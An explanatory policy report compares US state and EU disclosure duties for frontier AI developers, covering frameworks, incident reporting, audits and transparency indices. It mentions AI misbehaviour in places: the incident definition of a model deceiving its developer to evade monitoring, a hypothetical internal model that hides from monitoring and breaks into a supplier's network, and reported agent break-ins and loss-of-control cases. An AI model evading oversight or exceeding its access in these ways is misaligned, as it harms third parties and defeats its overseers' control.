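The frontier AI framework is a standing document about the company's methods. In California it must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and handles risks from its internal use of AI. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The developer must review the framework each year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

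A transparency report covers a particular model and is due by the day of release. Every frontier developer must include information such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Much of the required information would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps the developers took to follow their framework. A developer can put all this in the "system card" that companies already tend to publish with a new model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the large developers' summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies.

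Outsiders can use these documents to compare what a company promised with what it reports having done, and they can test the released model to see whether it behaves as described. But the public gets only a summary of the risk assessment and has no right to the test questions, the raw results or the full analysis. A company could truthfully write in its summary that outside evaluators were involved, even if they had only a few days with the model.

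Releasing a model means making it available to a third party for use or modification. Sharing it with an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

The public gets less safety information under the European rules than under the three state laws. Under the Code, a developer publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. But the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train any general-purpose model, which the state laws do not.

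### What only officials receive

Every three months, a large developer must send state officials a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. In California, the developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer notifies the officials in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the change. The reporting duty covers assessments the developer has made and does not itself set how many it must make.

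Officials in California, New York and Illinois also receive incident reports. The public cannot obtain these or the quarterly summaries through public-records requests. California's legislators justified this by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. California's emergency office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause permitting this does not mention the quarterly summaries. New York's legislature allowed the state's office to share both.

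The public is due to receive a yearly summary of incidents, with names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident might identify the company, and leaving them out to protect it might mean other developers learn very little.

The EU's AI Office receives more information about each model on the market. A developer following the Code gives it the full framework, which includes an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Before or at release, the developer also submits a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must mention developments that could affect risk more widely, such as a new way of making models more capable or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. On request, the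 developer must supply a detailed description of the model's architecture and tests.

A California official and an AI Office official can thus know different things about the same company, and neither can look up what the other has. The California official receives a regular summary of risks from internal models but can read only the published version of the framework, from which the company may have removed passages. The AI Office official sees the whole framework and the full case for each release, but the Code does not require a quarterly filing on internal use.

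The EU's AI Act requires model providers to disclose some information to companies that build on their models. A firm building a medical chatbot, for example, needs to know what the underlying model can do and where it fails. The European Commission supplies a form that marks which items are for these companies, which are for the AI Office and which are for national authorities. Developers that do not follow the Code must show that they comply in another way and report to the AI Office on what they have done, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

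In California and Illinois, an employee whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a substantial danger to the Attorney General without going through management. The company may not punish the employee for it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
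- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth depend on the term "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer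 or user. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

The bar is high enough that the theft of a model's weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. Only the fourth clause, on deception, covers near misses. It applies only if catastrophic risk has materially increased, and the developer will usually be the first to judge whether it has. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Assuming the break-in injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it would qualify only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth clause describes.

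The EU Code covers more incidents than California's law, so an event can be reportable under the Code but not in California. A serious cybersecurity breach is reportable under the Code if the developer's model led to it, even if no one is injured. This includes cyberattacks and the theft of weights. Serious harm to one person's mental or physical health is also reportable, as is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

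European incident reports must also be more detailed. In the states, the initial report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. The first EU report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the company records any information it does not yet have as missing. The final report adds an analysis of the causes, including what the user or attacker typed and which safeguards failed. Another developer would need these details to prevent a similar incident.

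### One developer's year

Arden is an imaginary company in 2028, when all these duties should be in force unless legislators change or repeal them. It has revenue of $2 billion, follows the EU Code and sells a frontier model in all three states and in Europe. It has already published its framework on its website. The same document may work in every jurisdiction, since METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53.

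On Wednesday 1 March, Arden's board raises the level of capability at which the company adds extra safeguards. The company must give the AI Office the full new version of its safety policy within five business days, by 8 March. Under the state laws, it has until 31 March to publish the change and the reasons for it. None of the three states requires an official to approve the new level.

Arden releases a new model on 15 March. By that day, it must publish its transparency report and send its Model Report to the AI Office. If the AI Office thinks Arden is acting in good faith, Arden can send the main points of the Model Report on time and the full version by 5 April, 15 business days later. If this is one of Arden's most capable models, Arden should also send the AI Office an updated Model Report by 15 September, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

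The first quarter ends on 31 March. Arden then has 30 days under New York's guidance to file its summary of risks from internal use, so the summary is due on 30 April.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 June, Arden's staff discover that a model used inside the company has hidden its activity from their monitoring software and broken into a supplier's network. They conclude that this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arden must report the incident in New York and Illinois within 72 hours, in Europe within five days and in California within 15 days.

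| Event in 2028 | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework changed, 1 March | Published by 31 March | Published by 31 March | Published by 31 March | Sent to AI Office by 8 March |
| Model released, 15 March | Report published by release | Report published by release | Report published by release | Full report to AI Office by release, or by 5 April after an interim report |
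| Quarter ends, 31 March | Summary every three months, or on Arden's own reasonable schedule | Summary by 30 April, unless the office agrees otherwise | Summary every three months, unless the agency agrees otherwise | No quarterly summary |
| Break-in discovered, 9 a.m. on 5 June | 20 June | 9 a.m. on 8 June | 9 a.m. on 8 June | 10 June |

If the break-in put lives in immediate danger, Arden would have to tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 6 June in all three states. If it had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid or other critical infrastructure, the EU deadline would have been 7 June. If Arden's staff had judged that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, Arden would not have had to send the states an incident report, but the EU deadline would still have applied.

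The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish. California's legislature had considered a 72-hour deadline in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but settled on 15 days in SB 53.

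Arden must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. If it does so on 1 August, its final report is due by 30 September. The state laws allow a company to amend its first report but do not require it to. The state offices might therefore learn of the break-in two days before the AI Office but never receive an explanation of its cause.

If Arden failed to report the incident at all, California could fine it up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its annual revenue. New York and Illinois could each fine it the same amount for a first violation. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The EU could fine Arden up to about $60 million.

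Illinois is the only jurisdiction where some dates remain unclear. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the annual independent audit are not required until 2028. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also gives 2028 for transparency reporting. The enacted text sets no separate date for the transparency report, which suggests that the duty begins in 2027. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under the framework, which Illinois will not require until 2028. The difference is small in practice, because California already requires the same report and New York will from January 2027.

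### Systems that make decisions about people

Other laws apply based on what a system is used for, and cover systems that make consequential decisions about people. The EU AI Act classes systems used in hiring and in assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer must document how the system works and give the employer or bank instructions covering its accuracy and limitations. The employer or bank must then tell people that it is using the system to make or support decisions about them.

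These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in consequential decisions, then delayed it. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law no longer requires companies to run risk-management programmes or assess each system's impact. It mainly requires them to tell people when an automated system contributes to an important decision about them, and to give anyone the decision goes against an explanation and a way to seek human review.

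A notice can be more useful to the person affected than a frontier developer's framework, since it may give them grounds to challenge a particular decision. It is less informative for a regulator, because one applicant's rejection does not show whether the system rejects older applicants more often. Somebody has to collect many cases to find that out.

### What developers may withhold

In all three states, a developer may remove passages from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years.

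There are good reasons to allow redactions. A framework that explained exactly how a company detects attempts to steal its model would help thieves, and a detailed account of a biological-weapons test could itself be dangerous. But the developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and its lawyers may see an embarrassing test result as a trade secret. SB 53 requires the company to keep the redacted passages but doesn't require it to send them to the emergency office, so staff there may be no better able to question a redaction than anyone else. New York's office can make rules, and the legislature specifically suggested that it could require developers to submit their frameworks.

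The EU deals with this problem by letting companies leave commercial secrets out of the public version of a Model Report. The AI Office gets a fuller version, redacted only where national security law requires it, and European law obliges officials to keep it confidential. This protects the company's secrets from its rivals, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to notice problems and act on them.

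### Free speech and compelled disclosure

In the United States, a company can argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The Supreme Court allowed some disclosure requirements in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements. A state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts examine other compelled speech much more strictly.

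Two 2024 decisions from the federal appeals court that covers California show how disclosure duties could conflict with free-speech protections. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give their views on contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material. Companies had to give those assessments to the state only on request, so keeping a report confidential does not remove the free-speech problem.

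A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts, but assessing how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe involves prediction and judgement. A developer could therefore argue that the state is compelling it to give an opinion on a disputed scientific question. The state could answer that SB 53 concerns the safety of the company's own product, where regulators have long required warnings and test results, and that it lets developers choose their own thresholds and methods. The Ninth Circuit cases are an imperfect guide because both involved judgements about other people's speech.

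The AI company xAI has already sued over a separate California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend that law while the case continued. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a different kind of information, so it does not settle how courts would treat a law that forces developers to assess catastrophic risk.

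### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state AI laws, and some members have tried to. A 2025 budget bill included a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to draft a national law to replace them. To override a state law, the federal government would still need to win in court, pass a law or issue a regulation that Congress had authorised, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

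Following three states' rules instead of one adds only a modest burden for a company with $2 billion in revenue, because the definitions are almost identical and one framework can serve all three states. Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company should not have to follow different rules in every state, and Arden's case gives them some support, since one incident led to three state reports with two different deadlines. The bigger risk for AI safety policy is that Congress could displace the state duties without creating equivalent ones. According to Crowell & Moring, a later executive order set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model under the scheme.

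The state laws already allow for federal rules. California and New York can let developers satisfy their incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal replacement only if it also requires comparable independent audits. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

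As of late November 2026, New York was still going ahead. According to the National Law Review, the state had opened its developer portal and told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, and its Attorney General had announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI laws.

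## Whether AI developers' disclosures are complete, accurate and checked

Researchers were measuring how much AI developers disclose before any state required them to disclose anything. The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford University and elsewhere began in 2023. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers something a company could make public, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model, and a satisfactory disclosure earns one point. Most of the companies submitted their own reports, but the researchers had to find the information for the other six themselves.

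A company with a dangerous model can score well, because the index measures openness about risk rather than the level of risk. The scores are also based largely on the companies' own statements.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Material already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports, including newly released material |
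| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports, or the researchers' own searches for six companies |

The average rose in 2024 mainly because the researchers asked companies for reports. On average, each company released new information on about 17 indicators. The 17-point fall in 2025 does not mean that the industry became that much more secretive, because the researchers replaced many indicators that year and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter criteria for several others. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

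Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The new indicators alone cannot explain so large a drop, since Amazon's score fell by only two points.

Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have on the economy. The lack of usage data makes it hard for outsiders to study misuse. Companies are more open about testing, but they seldom give enough detail for an outsider to repeat a test. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability.

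IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. If that is right, publishing a ranking will not be enough to make them much more open.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Starting in 2023, 16 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

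A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, but one with excellent, undisclosed security gets the same score as one with none. The study is therefore better evidence that the public cannot check these promises than that companies broke them.

The promise companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025. Twelve developers have published one. IBM is not among them, despite its score on the transparency index. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months, but did not publish the final version until August.

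*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and specified no capability level at which the company would pause development.

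Developers can fairly object to the first of these criteria, since nobody has a grounded way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because even without that estimate a company can name a test result that would make it pause.

These grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and there is no standard external audit.

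### Changes that developers did not announce

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. To find out how often readers would notice such changes, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its changes. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each important change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

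The companies clearly announced about 36% of the important changes. They mentioned another 34% only vaguely, for example by naming a group of commitments without making clear whether they had become stronger or weaker, and did not mention the other 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies did not clearly announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

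The figures depend heavily on judgement. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of its decisions individually, and nobody else coded the documents independently. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, he counted it as weaker, which raises the share of weakenings. A company may also have good reason to drop a commitment, such as a test that no longer works. Even so, the gap between 70% and 52% is a reason for suspicion, and it appeared in seven of the eight pairs where Zhu could make the comparison.

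California requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change, but a company can give honest reasons for a revision without listing every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes that the law require such a list. Complying would take little work. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy with each new version of its voluntary policy. In the one Anthropic revision that Zhu traced in full, the copy showed all five important changes, two of which would not have been clear from the company's written summaries alone. xAI, by contrast, published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

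### The first year of SB 53

From January 2026, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law does not create a register of the companies it covers, so the public has no official list to use when checking who has complied.

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for regulators and kept their voluntary policies. Anthropic's document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, dates from December 2025. Its change log describes four versions up to July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the reported changes.

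OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), OpenAI promised to assess every new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give each risk a level from one to three, and the level would determine the safeguards. On loss of control, OpenAI promises more in this framework than in its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which reportedly has no separate assessment for that risk.

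That difference is central to the best-documented allegation that a company has broken SB 53. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group could find no risk levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices match what regulators require.

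OpenAI may have assigned the levels and failed to disclose them, or it may have failed to assess the risk and never assigned them. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. The case also raises the question of whether a developer can satisfy the framework it published to comply with the law by following a different one, which no court has answered.

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by mid-November 2026. The public also cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported to the state, because California's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

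California's main legal action so far relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Those penalties are far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but unfair-competition law covers many kinds of misleading statements, and a nuisance claim lets the state ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models.

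The suit includes the clearest example so far of information that emerged because an official asked for it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Bonta states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts OpenAI's own reports of losing control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

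OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing independent reports, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

### True statements that tell the reader little

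SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Even an accurate disclosure may not give readers enough information to judge the risk.

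A developer's published risk threshold may be too vague to show whether a model has crossed it, or what should happen if it has. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a "high" cyber risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

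A developer can also choose which test to use, or which version of its model to test. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and had disclosed that it was experimental. The version that the public could download ranked far lower when it was tested later. LMArena measures how much people like the answers, not safety, but a developer could do the same with a safety test by entering a version that refuses more requests than the one it sells.

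A test score may mean little without a comparison. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined Google's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry. Google had published the model's scores on several multiple-choice tests but not how human experts would score on them, so readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

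Google was also late in publishing information about the same model. People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025, but Google published the first model card for it, a short document about the model and its tests, about three weeks later. That was too late for anyone who had to decide in March whether to use the model. Google called the early release experimental. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their summaries by the day of release, which addresses the delay but not the other three problems.

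### How an outside check works

Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons. Independent verification of that claim requires someone to choose and pay an auditor the developer does not control. With only the published report and the public version of the model, the auditor can look for contradictions but cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. To find out, the auditor needs a version without the usual safeguards, the raw answers from the developer's tests and a chance to question the staff who ran them.

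With that access, the auditor can check the records to see whether the developer ran the test when it says it did, repeat the test to see whether the result holds, and assess whether the test would have detected the danger if it existed. Each task is harder than the last, and the third requires expertise in biology as well as AI. Many compliance audits only check the records, so a company could pass every year with a test that no model would ever fail.

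If an auditor reports only to the company, the report may help the company's engineers, but officials and the public learn nothing. A public report informs them too, but it has to leave out details that would help an attacker. If the company can edit the report, readers also need to know what the company removed.

From 2028, annual audits will give Illinois officials an outsider's account of whether a company did what it promised, which California and New York do not require. But developers must arrange the audits themselves, so unless the state steps in, they will choose and pay their own auditors.

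In 2025, California legislators considered two bills on outside checks of AI, neither of which became law that year. SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have had more protection in lawsuits brought by people harmed by their AI. This would have given developers a reason to submit to checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

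In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and how staff use them, which an annual auditor might learn about only months later. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company that can end the arrangement has some power over what the evaluators are willing to report. Evaluators who work closely with staff may also become more sympathetic to the company.

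### What happened in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative, randomly dividing 473 factories into two groups.

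One group of factories kept the old system. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team then repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported honestly. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had simply written down a number just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories they inspected cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it the most.

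The factories, the law and the pollution limits were the same in both groups, so the arrangements for auditors caused the difference. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so the result does not show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without central payment and repeat measurements.

An AI version might have large developers pay into a fund that the state would use to hire evaluators and assign them to developers. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat for two reasons. Pollution inspectors compare a reading with a legal limit, while an AI auditor may have only the developer's own vaguely worded framework. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, whereas few people can test a frontier model, and AI companies want to hire them. Three contributors to the 2026 Carnegie report on SB 53, by Singer and colleagues,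 show how small the field is. According to the report, after finishing their work on it, one joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third went to the California emergency office that receives incident reports.

### Employees as a check

Employees can reveal problems that an auditor did not know to look for. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers and bars contracts and company rules that would silence them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen notes that these employees may also report suspected breaches of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

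The protection covers few people. An engineer who works on a model's speed and sees that colleagues have skipped a safety test may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. Other employment laws may protect some of the people left out, but an employee who needs a lawyer to find out is less likely to speak up. The Attorney General's first annual report on these disclosures is due in 2027, so nobody outside the government can yet say whether anyone has used the protection.

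### The case for and against compulsory checks

Developers have reasonable objections to further checks. Audits take time from staff who would otherwise run safety tests, and smaller companies have fewer such staff. Each outsider with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. Developers also have to describe the same work in several formats, including a framework and transparency report for the states, a Model Report for Europe and, if they want a good score, a questionnaire for the transparency index. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into reporting.

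A common standard would reduce the duplication, and shared tests and report formats would make the companies easier to compare. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the companies fund and control the body, however, they will have the same conflict of interest as the factories in Gujarat.

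Critics of SB 53 think it relies too much on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and would probably reach only egregious cases. The group adds that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, and could abandon an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version.

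Events in the first year support much of this criticism. The Midas Project, a small non-profit, made the main public allegation under SB 53 by comparing OpenAI's documents, and the Attorney General's investigation followed an attack that the victim had disclosed. But the Midas Project's complaint was stronger because OpenAI was now legally required to follow its framework. Under the voluntary system, the group could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise.

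The cost objection is also weaker for the largest companies. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company may have had a commercial motive, since rules that a large company can easily afford may hold back its smaller rivals. A law could limit that effect by applying the most expensive checks only to large developers, as Illinois does with its audits.

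The size of fines also matters, because a company may find it cheaper to break a disclosure law than to comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives the example of AB 2013, California's law on training data, which has no clear enforcement procedure. According to the paper, the state will probably rely on unfair-competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, that fine is trivial unless a court counts thousands of violations.

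## What mandatory disclosure has achieved in other fields

California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so nobody can yet measure whether it reduces harm from AI. Older disclosure laws cover tap water, mines, restaurants, surgeons and factories. Economists have studied several of these laws by comparing people or companies that had to disclose with similar ones that did not.

Disclosure can reduce harm in three ways. The people who receive the information may choose differently, as when a diner avoids a dirty restaurant. The discloser may change its conduct, either to avoid embarrassment or because compiling the figures draws managers' attention to a problem. Or regulators and researchers may learn something that helps them write a better rule or build a better defence. The case for transparency as capacity building depends mainly on what regulators and researchers learn, but most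 of the measured successes came in other ways.

### Restaurant grades and diners' choices

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene, which most of them soon had to display. In a 2003 study, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, diners responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified over whether to adopt grading.

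That finding is now in serious doubt. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the records to cover 1983–2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling by 1998. After 1998 they fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state had made the end of a regional outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

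In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their original comparison but accept that the effect is not statistically significant when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines, but it cannot explain why hospital admissions started falling years before grading began.

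Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on diners and inspection scores. But scores may rise because inspectors become more generous, even if kitchens are no cleaner. Ho's earlier paper *Fudging the Nudge* examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. It found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws.

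There is better evidence that diners respond to hygiene scores when they see them while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review website Yelp began showing San Francisco restaurants' scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with the others. Adding a prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions for them by a further 9%, and a restaurant that received a warning was less likely to receive another. The study did not measure whether fewer people fell ill.

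### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that showed how many heart surgery patients died in the care of particular hospitals and surgeons. The figures accounted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon often knows more about a patient's chances than the official records show. A surgeon could therefore improve a score by operating on patients who were healthier than their records suggested.

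In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) looked for this effect in national data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They studied all patients at risk of needing heart surgery, because counting only those who had it would have made a surgeon who turned away the sickest appear to be saving lives.

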